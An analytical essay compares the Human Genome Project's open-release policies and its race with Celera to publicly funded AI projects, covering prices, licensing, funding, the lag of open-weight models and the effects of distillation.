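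Prior art would do much less for a public AI project. A company needs a patent to stop others from using something they can see, but an AI company can keep its training methods secret, and patent law does not require it to reveal them because someone else has published something similar. If a public project published a better way of filtering training text, nobody could then patent that method as new, but a private laboratory with an even better method could keep using its own in secret. Google has a patent on the transformer, the design behind most large language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have built their businesses on transformers.

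Scale also protects the leading companies, because few others could afford the compute to train a frontier model, even with a complete, unpatented method. Publishing methods early would still be worth the small effort, since a company would then find it harder to patent them later and demand a fee from the public project. But early publication would not weaken a company that is already ahead.

### Holding down the price

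A seller competing with a free version of its product can charge only for what its own version adds. Celera planned for this. Eisenberg explains that the company could promise to release the raw sequence eventually because it could still sell earlier access, software, and annotations (notes on where the genes are and what they might do). Venter told the hearing that nobody would pay for the company's database if it wasn't the best available.

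The price effect seems to have been a by-product of the genome project's release policies. *Bermuda's Legacy* (Contreras, 2010) lists five aims behind those policies, including coordination and limiting patents, and undercutting a competitor isn't among them. The effect also took time, since Celera kept selling subscriptions until 2005, two years after the consortium declared the sequence complete. That timing fits the idea that free data destroyed the market, but it doesn't show how far free data had already lowered Celera's prices.

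Publishing an AI model's weights has a similar effect. A company that keeps its weights private decides what everyone pays to use the model. Once the weights are public, any firm with suitable hardware can offer the same model, and competition between these firms pushes the price down towards the cost of running it.

A model whose weights are free still costs money to use. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out that somebody has to pay for processors, adapt the model to its task, connect it to other software and keep the service running. They therefore want governments to pay for running models as well as training them. Using the genome also took computers and expertise, but a biologist could look up one gene for very little money, while a hospital that uses a language model all day has to pay for every answer.

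The better an open model is, the more it limits what a private company can charge. Suppose a finished task is worth $100 to a customer and a failed one costs $50 to fix. A frontier model that succeeds 90% of the time is worth an average of $85 per attempt, and an open model that succeeds 60% of the time is worth $40. If the two cost the same to run, the frontier company can charge up to $45 more per attempt before the customer switches. An open model that succeeded 88% of the time would cut that difference to $3.

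The gap matters even more when mistakes are expensive. If a botched task costs $200, the frontier model is still worth $70 per attempt, but the weaker open model does more harm than good. The customer won't use it even for free, so it doesn't limit what the frontier company can charge. A public model well below the frontier could make translation or routine summaries cheaper without affecting the price of difficult engineering work, where a frontier company may hope to earn much of its money.

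Chinese companies have provided the best-known test so far. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. On its own service, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, which performed about as well on many tests of mathematics and programming. That June, OpenAI cut the price of its newer model, o3, by 80%, to $8 per million output tokens.

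The cut may have had causes other than competition from DeepSeek. OpenAI said it had found a more efficient way to run the model, and it was also competing with Google. Anthropic charged $15 for each new version of its mid-sized Sonnet model throughout 2025, the same as the year before, so cheap open models evidently didn't force every company to lower its prices. List prices are also an imperfect guide, since one model may use several times as many tokens as another to do the same job. A better test would be whether the price of particular tasks fell soon after an open model could do them.

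DeepSeek is a private company, which makes the episode awkward for advocates of public AI. In 1998 only the Human Genome Project was giving away a sequence of the whole human genome. Today companies already publish strong models, and a public model would push prices down further only if it were better or cheaper to run. Tan and colleagues compared monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in late May 2025. One of Meta's smaller Llama models had 6 million. Pythia, from the nonprofit group EleutherAI, had 900,000, and a small version of OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, had 29,000. Downloads are a crude measure of use, but the ratio of about 200 to 1 between Llama and OLMo suggests that few customers saw OLMo as an alternative.

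Tan and colleagues reply that companies can stop publishing models at any time, or attach stricter terms to the next one. A public project could then keep a free option available. This is a good argument for maintaining the ability to build competitive models, but doing so would be expensive, because a published model soon falls behind. The human genome didn't change during the race, so once the public sequence was as complete as Celera's, Celera could never regain its lead by sequencing the same genome again. But a private laboratory can regain its lead over a public model by training a better one, perhaps within months, so a public project would need to keep releasing competitive models.

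### Catching errors and laggards

The consortium used its release rules to manage its own centres. Each centre declared on a shared website which regions of the genome it meant to sequence. In 1997 the participants limited a centre's claims to about three times what it had released in the previous year, so that no centre could reserve regions merely by promising to sequence them. They also agreed to exchange raw data, which two centres would each reassemble and compare with what the original laboratory had published.

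Elbert Branscomb, who directed the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called the result "punishment by public humiliation". Robert Waterston recalled that unreleased sequence didn't count. Outsiders also followed the new data. Tom Maniatis, a Harvard biologist, checked it every night for genes active in nerve cells, and once rang Branscomb to ask whether his group could fill a gap.

The pressure increased after Celera appeared. Sulston recalls that his centre had to treble its output in less than a year while adding new sequence every day to a public database, where anyone could see its progress. The five largest centres also held a conference call each Friday, when each reported its production for the week and forecast its future output. Those calls would have revealed a slow centre even if the data had stayed private, so it is hard to say how much publishing the data helped keep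 the centres on pace.

Some scientists thought daily release would do more harm than good. One participant in the Bermuda meeting said people were uncomfortable "baring their soul on a nightly basis". Maynard Olson, a geneticist who favoured open data, boycotted the meeting. He argued that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machines had been working properly. Venter and a colleague made a similar case in *Science* and said that a practice that suited a few large centres shouldn't bind everyone. The distinction between rough and finished data only partly answered these reasonable objections, because a user in a hurry might still rely on the rough version.

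Daily release also meant that others could publish the first analysis of data before the scientists who had produced it. From December 2000, NHGRI let data producers reserve the first large-scale analysis of their raw data for themselves. After a dispute over such restrictions, it proposed in 2003 to drop them and rely on users to be courteous, accepting that some would not be.

Several AI projects now share much more than a finished model. The Allen Institute publishes OLMo's weights, training data, code and logs, as well as copies of the model saved during training. Marin, which began at Stanford, comes closest to daily release. Its researchers post a plan for each experiment before running it, and anyone can follow the results, including failures, as they come in. OLMo and Switzerland's Apertus are very open, but outsiders mostly see the work after it is done, too late to stop a mistake.

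Catching a mistake early can save a lot of money in AI, because a training run may occupy thousands of processors for weeks. If an outsider notices that a batch of training text contains the answers to a test, or that a setting has made training unstable, the team can stop the run and fix the problem. A public record of failed experiments also saves other laboratories from repeating them. Private companies learn from their own failures but have little reason to publish them, so a group of public laboratories that shared theirs would have an advantage over any one company working alone.

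Dividing up the work would be harder than it was for the genome. One centre could sequence part of chromosome 8 while another worked on chromosome 21, and the pieces still fitted together. Training a large model is usually one continuous process on closely connected machines, so centres in different cities can't each train a part of it. Laboratories can more easily share other tasks, such as cleaning text in different languages, running small experiments and testing the model.

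They would also find it harder to tell who was falling behind. A base is right or wrong, and the consortium could count how many each centre had released, but a model's abilities can't be counted that way. A team can raise its score on a published test without making its model more useful, so public scores could make the wrong laboratory look as if it were behind. Even so, coordination seems the most likely of the four effects to carry over to AI, because it doesn't require the public project to be at the frontier.

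### Giving Congress a reason to pay

By June 1998 the US government had spent about $1.9 billion on the genome. Venter and Perkin-Elmer were offering to finish most of the sequence in three years for a tenth of the federal programme's cost. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chaired the House hearing that month, read out a newspaper column by William Haseltine, the head of another genomics company, who wanted Congress to spend the money on smaller university projects instead.

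In his written testimony, *The Human Genome Project*, Collins (1998) named two differences between the public and private plans: quality and access. Venter's method was untested on a genome as large as the human one, and Collins expected it to leave tens of thousands of gaps that Venter's company had no plans to fill. On access, he preferred daily to quarterly data release because any delay could waste researchers' effort. He also mentioned the company's plan to patent between 100 and 300 sets of genes.

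So daily release was only part of the case for continuing to fund the public project, and perhaps the smaller part. The committee spent a good deal of time on the quality of the sequence. Olson predicted more than 100,000 serious gaps in the private sequence. Venter answered that speed did not mean poor quality, and that his sequence would be at least as accurate as that of the best public groups. Vernon Ehlers, a Republican and a physicist, suggested that the real contrast was between a bureaucratic approach that avoided risk and a more modern one, and Venter agreed.

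Roscoe Bartlett, another Republican, raised the issue of access most directly when he asked how to get the benefits of competition and still make the knowledge widely available. Collins replied that a vigorous public effort was "the best insurance" that the data would stay accessible. Celera later failed to make its quarterly releases, which supported his view.

The hearing was a weak test of this argument, because none of the witnesses wanted to end the public project. Venter urged Congress to consider increasing its budget, and Calvert closed by saying he very much doubted that Congress would cut it. But Sulston, who wasn't a neutral observer, believed that Venter wanted the project closed and that some in Congress were still pressing for this in 1999. He thought the Wellcome Trust had been important because it was British, so Congress had no control over its money. A public AI project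 with funders in several countries would have similar protection.

Tan and colleagues make much the same argument for public AI as Collins made for the genome. They answer the objection that companies already offer good models cheaply by arguing that a company can later withdraw a model or change its terms. This is a fair point about services whose weights stay private, but it is weaker against companies that publish their weights, because nobody can take back copies that others have already downloaded. A public project could still offer more than these companies by publishing its training data and code. According to Tan and colleagues, the companies that make the most powerful open models mostly still fail to explain what data they used or how they tested the result.

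Advocates of public AI, however, can make only half of Collins's case. He could tell Congress that the public product would be both free and better, and he could point to the roughly 10% of the human sequence that laboratories had already put into GenBank in finished or nearly finished form. Most public AI projects offer models that are more open than commercial ones but less capable. Legislators may still decide that openness is worth paying for, but they would be funding a weaker product, which Collins never had to ask Congress to do.

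### What an AI project could release

The consortium's main product was DNA sequence, so deciding what to release was fairly simple. An AI project could publish at least five things, which serve different purposes.

| What the project releases | Effect on patents | Effect on prices | Help with coordination | Value in winning public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Little | Large, if the model is near the frontier | Others can test and adapt the model | High, because anyone can use the result |
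| Training data | Little | Indirect, by making it cheaper to build rivals | High | High, where the law allows release |
| Code | Some, for the methods it contains | Indirect | High | Moderate |
| Experiment logs | Some, as a dated record of methods | Little | Highest | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Little | Some, by showing when a cheaper model is good enough | High | High, if the results are good |

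A customer who can't tell whether a free model is good enough may keep paying for an expensive one to be safe. Public evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, could lead that customer to switch even if nobody had released a new model, provided they covered realistic work such as summarising medical records in Danish. They could also show that the expensive model is worth the money, so they put pressure on prices only where free models are nearly as good.

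Publishing training data raises difficulties that the genome rules didn't have to address. A project may have the right to train on a book or a news archive but not to republish it. In such cases it can publish a list of its sources and its data-cleaning code, so that others with legal access can rebuild the collection. Releasing weights is risky because a capable model can help people do serious harm. Logs and evaluations usually carry less of that risk, although a detailed account of a dangerous ability might carry as much.

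The timing of release also matters. NHGRI learned this when sequencing methods changed. Its 24-hour rule applied only to assembled sequence, and a laboratory that broke up a whole genome at once, as Celera did, might have nothing assembled until late in the project. It could have complied with the rule for a long time without releasing anything. In December 2000 the institute fixed this by requiring weekly release of the raw readings from the machines. A public AI project that promises to publish its model when training ends can also go a long time without releasing anything. EUROPA's full-size model, for example, isn't due until 2027. If its funders want other laboratories to find mistakes while there is still time to correct them, they would have to ask for the logs and test results during training.

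## When the private rival uses what the public project releases

Open release can't exclude a competitor, so Celera could download each morning what the consortium had posted overnight. Venter said openly that Celera would combine the public data with its own in the product it sold. The company gave much less back, so for a time its subscribers had everything the public project had and more. Despite this advantage, Celera lost its market, largely because the human genome is finite, a limit with no obvious equivalent in AI.

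### What Celera took

Sequencing laboratories measure their raw data by coverage, the average number of times they have read each base. The reads fall at random, so some bases are read many times and others are missed, and a laboratory needs several-fold coverage to close most of the gaps. Celera planned for tenfold coverage. According to Sulston, it stopped at just over fivefold and used the public data instead.

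Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three leaders of the public consortium, later calculated in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that Celera's 2001 analysis used 7.5-fold coverage from the consortium and 5.1-fold coverage from the company itself. About 60% of the sequence data therefore came from the consortium, as did all the mapping data, which Celera needed to place its assembled pieces on the chromosomes.

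Celera's paper gave a much lower figure for the public sequence, 2.9-fold, or 36% of the total. The counts differ because of how the company prepared the data. To break up any mistakes in the consortium's assembly, Celera's software cut the public sequence into simulated reads of 550 bases, and the company counted only those. But each simulated read overlapped the next by exactly half, which real reads never do. Waterston and colleagues cut up the finished sequence of chromosome 22 in the same way and gave the pieces to an assembly program. Half of the result lay in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 bases. With random reads, the figure was only 11,000, even though the program had two and a half times as much data. The cutting had evidently preserved most of the consortium's assembly work.

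Celera also produced a second assembly that explicitly followed the public map, and it used that one for the biological analysis in its paper.

Celera admitted using the public data but denied that it had needed to. California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams* reports that company officials said in February 2001 that the data had saved them time and about $60 million, but that their original plan would have worked. Venter and his colleagues later replied to Waterston and colleagues in the same journal, arguing that the public data had played little part in the assembly.

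*Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (Istrail, Sutton and colleagues, 2004) describes a new version of the genome that Celera built from its own 27 million reads. The only public data in it were 104,000 pairs of short sequences from the ends of large DNA fragments, which helped establish long-range order. By then the consortium had a nearly complete genome to compare it with. Celera's version contained 92.7% of that sequence, and 97% of it agreed with the public version on order and direction. It also had more than 200,000 gaps, most of which the company's scientists considered easy to close.

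This is good evidence that Celera's method could produce a useful draft. But the company finished this version in December 2001, ten months after its paper in *Science*, and had improved its software by then, so we can't tell from it what Celera could have published in February 2001 without the consortium's data. Venter told Holding (2004, *Celera defends human sequence*) that he hoped the new paper would end "all this whining". Waterston told the same reporter that the information would have been useful three years earlier and that the sequence still had lots of holes.

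Both sides accepted that free data had helped Celera publish sooner, so a public project deciding what to release doesn't need to settle who deserved the credit. Waterston and colleagues even counted this in favour of their own policy: "When speed truly matters, openness is the answer."

### What Celera gave back

Celera's ban on redistribution let very little data pass from the company to the public project. Academics could download only one million bases a week from Celera's website. At that rate, downloading the whole genome would have taken about 56 years. Those who wanted more needed a senior member of their institution to guarantee in writing that nobody would pass the data on. Privately funded users had to sign a formal agreement before downloading anything, as Smaglik (2000) reported in *Nature*.

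According to Sulston, the ban meant that a public sequencing laboratory couldn't look at Celera's data without risking a lawsuit. It also kept the data out of free tools such as Ensembl, a website that combines the genome with notes on its genes. Biologists often need to search all the available sequence at once. If several companies had imposed terms like Celera's, each would have held a separate part of the data, and nobody could lawfully have published a combined version.

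*Science* normally required anyone publishing a genome paper to deposit the sequence in a public database, but made an exception for Celera. The consortium, which had expected to publish in *Science* too, sent its paper to *Nature* in protest. Russo's *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd* reported that Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, later called the arrangement "an aberration" but wouldn't rule out another.

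The two sides had tried to agree on a joint database in December 1999. Sulston recounts that Tony White, the head of Celera's parent company, wanted to protect the merged data from commercial competitors for three to five years, while Collins would consider a year at most. Celera also wanted the consortium to stop producing and releasing sequence once the pooled data were enough for a draft. Celera blamed the public side for the failure. Paul Gilman, a Celera executive, told Nature in March 2000 that the company had offered to put its data in GenBank if users agreed not to compete with it. He said the public side had refused because its international agreements allowed no such limits.

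Celera had shared the fruit fly genome more freely. It sequenced that genome with a publicly funded group at Berkeley and put the sequence in the public databases without restrictions, although Gerald Rubin, the group's leader, had to hold the company to its promise. Rubin had a written agreement, and drug companies had less reason to pay for a fly's genome than for a human one. The consortium had neither advantage when it negotiated over the human sequence.

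### Why the lead ran out

A database that combines free and private data contains more than the free one, but only "until each genome in turn is finished", as Sulston noted when Celera moved on to the mouse.

Suppose there are 100 units to sequence and the public project releases 20 a year. The company copies each release and sequences another 15 units a year that nobody has done. After *t* years it has 35*t* units, of which 15*t* are exclusive to it. It has all 100 after about 2.9 years, when its exclusive units peak at about 43. From then on, the public project releases units that the company already has, so the number of exclusive units becomes 100 − 20*t*, which reaches zero at *t* = 5.

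| Years | Free to everyone | In the company's database | Exclusive to the company | Exclusive if the target never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| 2.9 | 57 | 100 | 43 | 43 |
| 3 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 45 |
| 4 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 |

When the target is endless, the company never runs out of new units, so its exclusive share, shown in the last column, keeps growing by 15 a year and reaches 75 in year five.

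The example assumes that both sides work at a steady speed, that copying is instant and free, and that every unit is worth the same. If the company adds 30 units a year instead of 15, it has the whole set after two years, including 60 units that only it has. Its lead is larger and comes sooner, but still ends in year five, because only the public project's speed determines when the whole set is freely available. If the public project's funding stopped after year three, however, the company in the original example would keep its 40 exclusive units for good.

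The real figures changed in a similar way. In January 2000 Celera announced that it had sequenced 81% of the genome and, with the public data, covered 90%. On Sulston's estimate, the consortium had about half the genome in useful draft form, and another 40% existed only as scattered reads in Celera's database. Many readers nevertheless took the announcement to mean that Celera had done nine times as much as the consortium. Waterston and colleagues found that a year after the announcement, Celera's combined assembly had only a few percent more sequence than the public one. Celera's lead shrank faster than in the example, partly because the consortium had sped up.

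Celera's business then declined. At its peak it had about 25 companies as subscribers, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data*. Sulston records that Venter stepped down as president in January 2002, when the shares were at a tenth of their highest value, and that the parent company turned to drug discovery. The free sequence probably wasn't the only cause of the share price collapse, because investors had abandoned technology and biotechnology companies generally. But it meant that Celera's product would soon offer little that wasn't available for free.

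Celera tried moving to a new target, the mouse genome. In July 2001 it announced a draft with fivefold coverage, when a public-private consortium had reached threefold. Some laboratories paid for Celera's version while saying they looked forward to the free one. Venter called unsuccessfully for an end to public funding of the mouse project. In principle, Celera could have stayed ahead of the public databases by moving on to other species. But it seems to have found too few customers, probably because drug companies cared far more about the human genome than any other.

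### A target that keeps moving

Frontier AI is more like a race with no fixed end, because a private laboratory can always try to train a better model. Customers also often want the newest model more than they wanted the previous one, whereas Celera's first genome was its most valuable.

The last column of the table still isn't quite right for AI, because it assumes that the public side never catches up with anything the company has done. Open developers do catch up with older private models. Suppose the private laboratories advance by 30 units a year and open models reach each level six months later. The laboratories then always have the newest 15 units to themselves. This lead can sustain them as long as customers pay extra for the latest abilities and each new model earns back what it cost to train.

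Private laboratories can also use what open projects publish. OpenAI took 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages, and never published the model's weights. Companies can use published methods too. If a public laboratory publishes a way to train models with half the compute, a company with a hundred times as many processors can use it and stay a hundred times ahead in effective compute. The public laboratory has then given up a temporary advantage it could have had by keeping the method secret.

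A private laboratory that uses what a public project releases doesn't harm the people who use the public model. A hospital that runs Apertus, for example, loses nothing when OpenAI reads the Apertus code. Such use is a problem for the project's funders only if the project's purpose is to overtake private laboratories, rather than to give people a free and inspectable tool.

Releasing its work can also hurt a public project politically, as Sulston saw in the genome race. A company can add public work to its own, point to the better result, and argue that the public project is unnecessary. The consortium could at least find its own data in Celera's paper. Private AI laboratories rarely publish full details of their training data, so a public AI project would find it harder to show a sceptical minister how much a rival had relied on its work.

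### How far behind the open models are

The lag between open and closed models is usually measured in months. Testers compare the release date of the best open model with that of the earliest closed model that performed as well. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index of capability, found an average lag of four months for the period from January to May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its other estimates, which range from three to seven months.

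Government testers get similar results. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the effects of holding back open models, reports that the institute put open models' overall lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten in tests it ran between January and September 2025. The US government's equivalent, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

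| Tester | Subject | Date of finding | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General capability | 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
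| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These numbers probably understate the open models' lag somewhat. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret, probably in part because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their models' scores. The estimates also start from a model's release, so they miss any lead a private laboratory gains by using a model internally before then.

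Even the same index can give different impressions of the lag. Epoch's four months corresponded to a gap of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, used Epoch's data from 2025 and put the lag at about a year, although Epoch's own estimate in October 2025 was three months. A difference of a month or two between any of these figures may not mean much. The lag in 2026 seems to be between four and ten months, with no clear sign that it is shrinking.

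But almost all of this evidence concerns private companies, including Z.ai and Moonshot, whose Kimi models have also been near the top of the open rankings. Models from public projects rank much lower.

Apertus came out in September 2025. In its developers' own tests of general language understanding, the larger version scored about the same as Llama 3.1 70B. Meta had made that model available for download about 14 months earlier, in July 2024, and it was not at the frontier even then. Apertus never aimed to match the best commercial models, but it started too late to compete.

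The public model would have aged quickly even if it had matched OpenAI's best in September 2025. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scores 150 on Epoch's index. By the end of April 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which scores 158, and Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 152. The margins of error are wide enough that Kimi K2.6 may be no better than GPT-5, but the public model would still have had an equally good free competitor within eight months.

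This is a problem for EUROPA, whose developers won the EU's contest in June 2026. If they matched that month's best private models a year later, Chinese companies would probably have been giving away equally good models for several months. The developers need to aim for where the frontier will be when they release, which is hard for a project that has to fix its plans in a contract.

### The share-alike licence that the consortium rejected

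As the talks with Celera failed, some of the consortium's scientists looked for a way to make the company give something back. Tim Hubbard, head of sequence analysis at the Sanger Centre, found a model in free software. Programmers who release code under a share-alike licence, also called copyleft, let anyone use, change and sell it, as long as any modified version they pass on carries the same terms. Companies can make money from Linux, the best-known example, but they can't distribute a closed version of it.

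Hubbard planned to attach a similar condition to the sequence from the consortium's five largest centres. Anyone could use the data for research or products and redistribute them, but could not add new restrictions on their redistribution or further development. Celera would have had to choose between leaving the public data out of its database and opening the combined version to everyone. The Wellcome Trust's head of legal matters drafted a licence. In March 2000 Nature reported that the public project was studying a click-through contract that would bind everyone who took the data, including Celera.

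The people who ran the public databases objected strongly to the licence. They had spent decades establishing that deposited data came without conditions, and if the consortium could add a condition, other depositors could too. They pointed out that companies such as Incyte had been selling databases that included public data for years without protest. They also worried about the consortium's foreign partners, some of whom had fought their own governments to get the Bermuda Principles accepted. They expected Celera to portray the licence as an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

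The consortium dropped the idea. Sulston had been drawn to it but came to agree with the critics, because free access for everyone, including companies, was the project's best selling point. He also says the consortium concluded that it couldn't legally enforce such a licence, since the data weren't its own to make rules about. Software licences rest on copyright in code that somebody wrote, but the human genome has no author.

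### HapMap's temporary version

The International HapMap Consortium, a later public project, tried something close to Hubbard's plan. In 2002 it started work on a $130 million map of common patterns of human genetic variation, based on DNA from 270 people. It released most of its data freely, but its members feared that a company would combine some of the data with its own, patent the resulting patterns, and stop others from using them.

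Users therefore had to click to accept a free licence before they could get the data on individual people's DNA. They promised not to prevent anyone else from using the data, and to share them only with people who had made the same promise. NHGRI's *International HapMap Consortium Widens Data Access* (2004) describes the terms and explains why the project abandoned them after about two years. Collins said that most researchers had been able to use the data as they wished. The licence was meant to keep the data available, but it kept them out of public databases, as Celera's terms had, because those databases let anyone download without signing anything. Ensembl, for example, had to wait until the licence ended.

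By December 2004 the project had released data on about a million single-letter differences between people, and a company called Perlegen had released data on 1.6 million more. Researchers also had better methods for finding patterns in these differences. The consortium decided it no longer needed the licence, because anyone could now work out the patterns from the published data, which made them obvious, and so nobody should be able to patent them.

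HapMap used its licence temporarily. The project was most vulnerable when it had released enough data for a company to build on but not enough to make the company's additions too obvious to patent. Once the map was nearly complete, openness protected it better than a contract could. A temporary licence won't work as well for a public AI project, because no later release makes the private laboratories' next improvement obvious. A share-alike licence for AI would have to stay in place permanently, along with its drawbacks.

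### Could such terms bind an AI developer?

A public AI project would have one legal advantage over the genome consortium, because people write its code and copyright protects that code. It isn't clear that copyright also covers the model's weights, since a computer produces them. A contract can restrict how the weights are used, but it binds only those who accept it. If someone posts a copy elsewhere, people who download it may never have agreed to the contract. Methods are the hardest to protect because copyright doesn't cover ideas. A private laboratory can read how a public model was trained and write its own code to do the same.

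Even a valid licence might not apply to what private laboratories do. Ordinary share-alike software licences take effect when someone distributes a modified copy, and a company that adapts a public model and sells access to it over the internet hasn't distributed anything. The Affero licence closes this loophole for software by also requiring a company to offer its modified code to people who use it over a network. A public AI project could write similar terms for weights.

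A share-alike condition would be harder to enforce on training data. Wikipedia's text has a share-alike licence. OpenAI included English Wikipedia in the training mix for GPT-3, kept the model closed, and has faced no successful demand under the licence to open it. Enforcing such a condition would require establishing that a model trained on the data counts as a modified version of the data, which laboratories would contest. They could also avoid disclosing which data they used. Celera's use of public sequence was visible in its results, but one dataset among thousands leaves few traces in a finished model.

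Share-alike terms would also deter other users. A hospital that adapted a share-alike model using patients' records might have to publish the new weights if it offered the model to other hospitals, and weights can reveal some of the text used to train them. Many such users would choose a Chinese model with no conditions instead. Since a public project already has trouble attracting users, it would lose more from this than the private laboratories would.

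A licence can set different terms for different users, however. Meta's licences for its Llama models have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. A public project could likewise let hospitals, universities and small companies use its model freely and ask only the largest companies to share their improvements. Those companies would probably choose not to use the model's weights, but they could still use the ideas behind it.

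A public body has more leverage over those who want something from it than over those who download what it has already released. The EU made open weights a condition of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge, so a winner must release its weights to get the computing time. Governments that give companies time on public supercomputers could similarly require them to publish the resulting model or its training data within a year. The government knows who these users are, has a contract with them, and can cut off their access, none of which was true of people who downloaded the genome. But the leading laboratories have their own computers and would never need to sign such a contract.

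### What open developers learn from private models

The consortium could learn almost nothing from Celera's product, because even looking at the data carried legal risk. AI companies can't protect their models so completely, because another developer can train on the answers a closed model gives its customers. In this process, called distillation, the developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the replies, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones.

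Distillation can be very cheap. In 2023 researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of instructions and good responses, then trained a small Llama model on them. This cost less than $600, and the resulting model, Alpaca, behaved much like the OpenAI model in short conversations. But later that year, researchers at Berkeley found that models trained this way picked up ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy. Distillation works better when the strong model's output includes its reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn the steps as well as the answer. In 2025 DeepSeek used worked solutions from its own R1 model to make much smaller models better at mathematics.

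Private laboratories' terms of service generally forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking such terms, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is right, the lag between open and closed models is short partly because of access that the private laboratories are trying to cut off. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this access matters, because these companies also have capable researchers and methods of their own.

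A publicly funded project could hardly open thousands of false accounts, but it could legally distil open models whose licences allow it, as DeepSeek's licence for R1 does. Distillation would make catching up cheaper, but it can only begin once the stronger model is available, so a project that relied on it would always be behind.

Private laboratories can also restrict how much they reveal. When OpenAI released o1, it showed customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, partly to stop competitors from training on it. A laboratory can limit suspicious accounts or keep its best model for a few trusted customers. A public project can't do any of this once it has published its weights.

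## What each side can spend

A public AI project that wants to keep up with private laboratories has to pay for one model after another, so the genome precedent depends on money as well as openness. By most counts, the public side had the larger budget in the genome race, though the ratio ranges from nine times Celera's budget to slightly less than Celera's, depending on what one counts. In AI, private laboratories have far more to spend by most counts.

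### Three prices for one genome

The $3 billion often given as the cost of the Human Genome Project was the projected cost of the American part. NHGRI puts the American total at about $2.7 billion, while the yearly figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* add up to $3.7 billion for 1990 to 2003. Inflation probably explains most of the difference, because the lower total appears to be in 1991 dollars. Both totals exclude spending by other countries and charities, but cover a lot besides human sequencing, such as work on yeast, worms, flies and mice, new technology, and research on ethics and law, which took 3% to 5% of each agency's yearly budget.

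The sequence itself was much cheaper. NHGRI estimates that the draft cost about $300 million worldwide over the 15 months from April 1999 to June 2000, and that finishing it cost another $150 million. Including the maps that had to come first and some earlier sequencing, the first human genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

When Venter offered to sequence the human genome for a tenth of the public budget, he was comparing a draft of one genome with a programme that covered several species and much else. Sulston (2002), in *Rivals*, a chapter of his memoir, notes that the public project had also promised a finished sequence, which Venter had not. Sulston thought finishing accounted for at least half the cost, though NHGRI's later figures imply about a third.

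### What Celera had and what it spent

Reports of Celera's initial funding vary. The Financial Times' *Rival strategies race to unravel genetic code* (1998) reported about $200 million from Perkin-Elmer, and Sulston says $300 million or more. According to the NZ Herald, Venter later put it at $350 million and described this as far more than any public body could afford. The US government spent $361 million on its genome programme in the 2000 fiscal year alone.

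Celera's accounts are a better guide to its spending. Applera's *Form 10-K* (2001), the annual report of Celera's renamed parent company, lists Celera's research and development spending as $43.7 million, $148.6 million and $164.7 million for the three years to June 2001. Celera had spent $192 million of this $357 million total by June 2000, when both sides announced their drafts. Some of the $192 million went to the fruit fly, the mouse and other work, so the human draft cost Celera less than that.

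On these figures, the public side spent about $1.60 on its draft for every dollar Celera spent. But Celera also used the public data, which its officials said had saved the company about $60 million. Adding that to Celera's spending lowers the ratio to 1.2. The NIH paid only 50–60% of the cost of the public draft, or $150 million to $180 million, which is slightly less than Celera spent. The public side outspent Celera because the Wellcome Trust and the Department of Energy also contributed.

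Celera could also raise money much faster than a government agency could. In March 2000 its parent sold about 4.4 million Celera shares at $225 each, raising about $990 million, more than three times the cost of the public draft. Pihl-Carey reported in BioWorld that the parent had originally hoped for about $300 million. The money came too late to affect the race to a draft, and Celera wanted it for research on proteins and new medicines.

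### How the public side kept up

The American genome budget grew by only 19% between 1998 and 2000, from $304 million to $361 million. The funders made a bigger change in how they divided the money. *Playing Politics* (Sulston, 2002) recounts that in March 1999 the NIH awarded $81.6 million over ten months to just three centres. The Whitehead Institute got $34.9 million, Washington University in St. Louis $33.3 million and Baylor College of Medicine $13.4 million. The Department of Energy put $40 million into its own sequencing institute.

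The Wellcome Trust released £48 million over 12 months so that the Sanger Centre could sequence a third of the draft, according to the Sanger Centre's *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000* (1999). That is about $77 million at $1.60 to the pound. The five largest centres therefore had roughly $199 million between them, while Celera spent $149 million on research in the year to June 2000. The ratio is about 1.3 to 1, although the periods don't match exactly.

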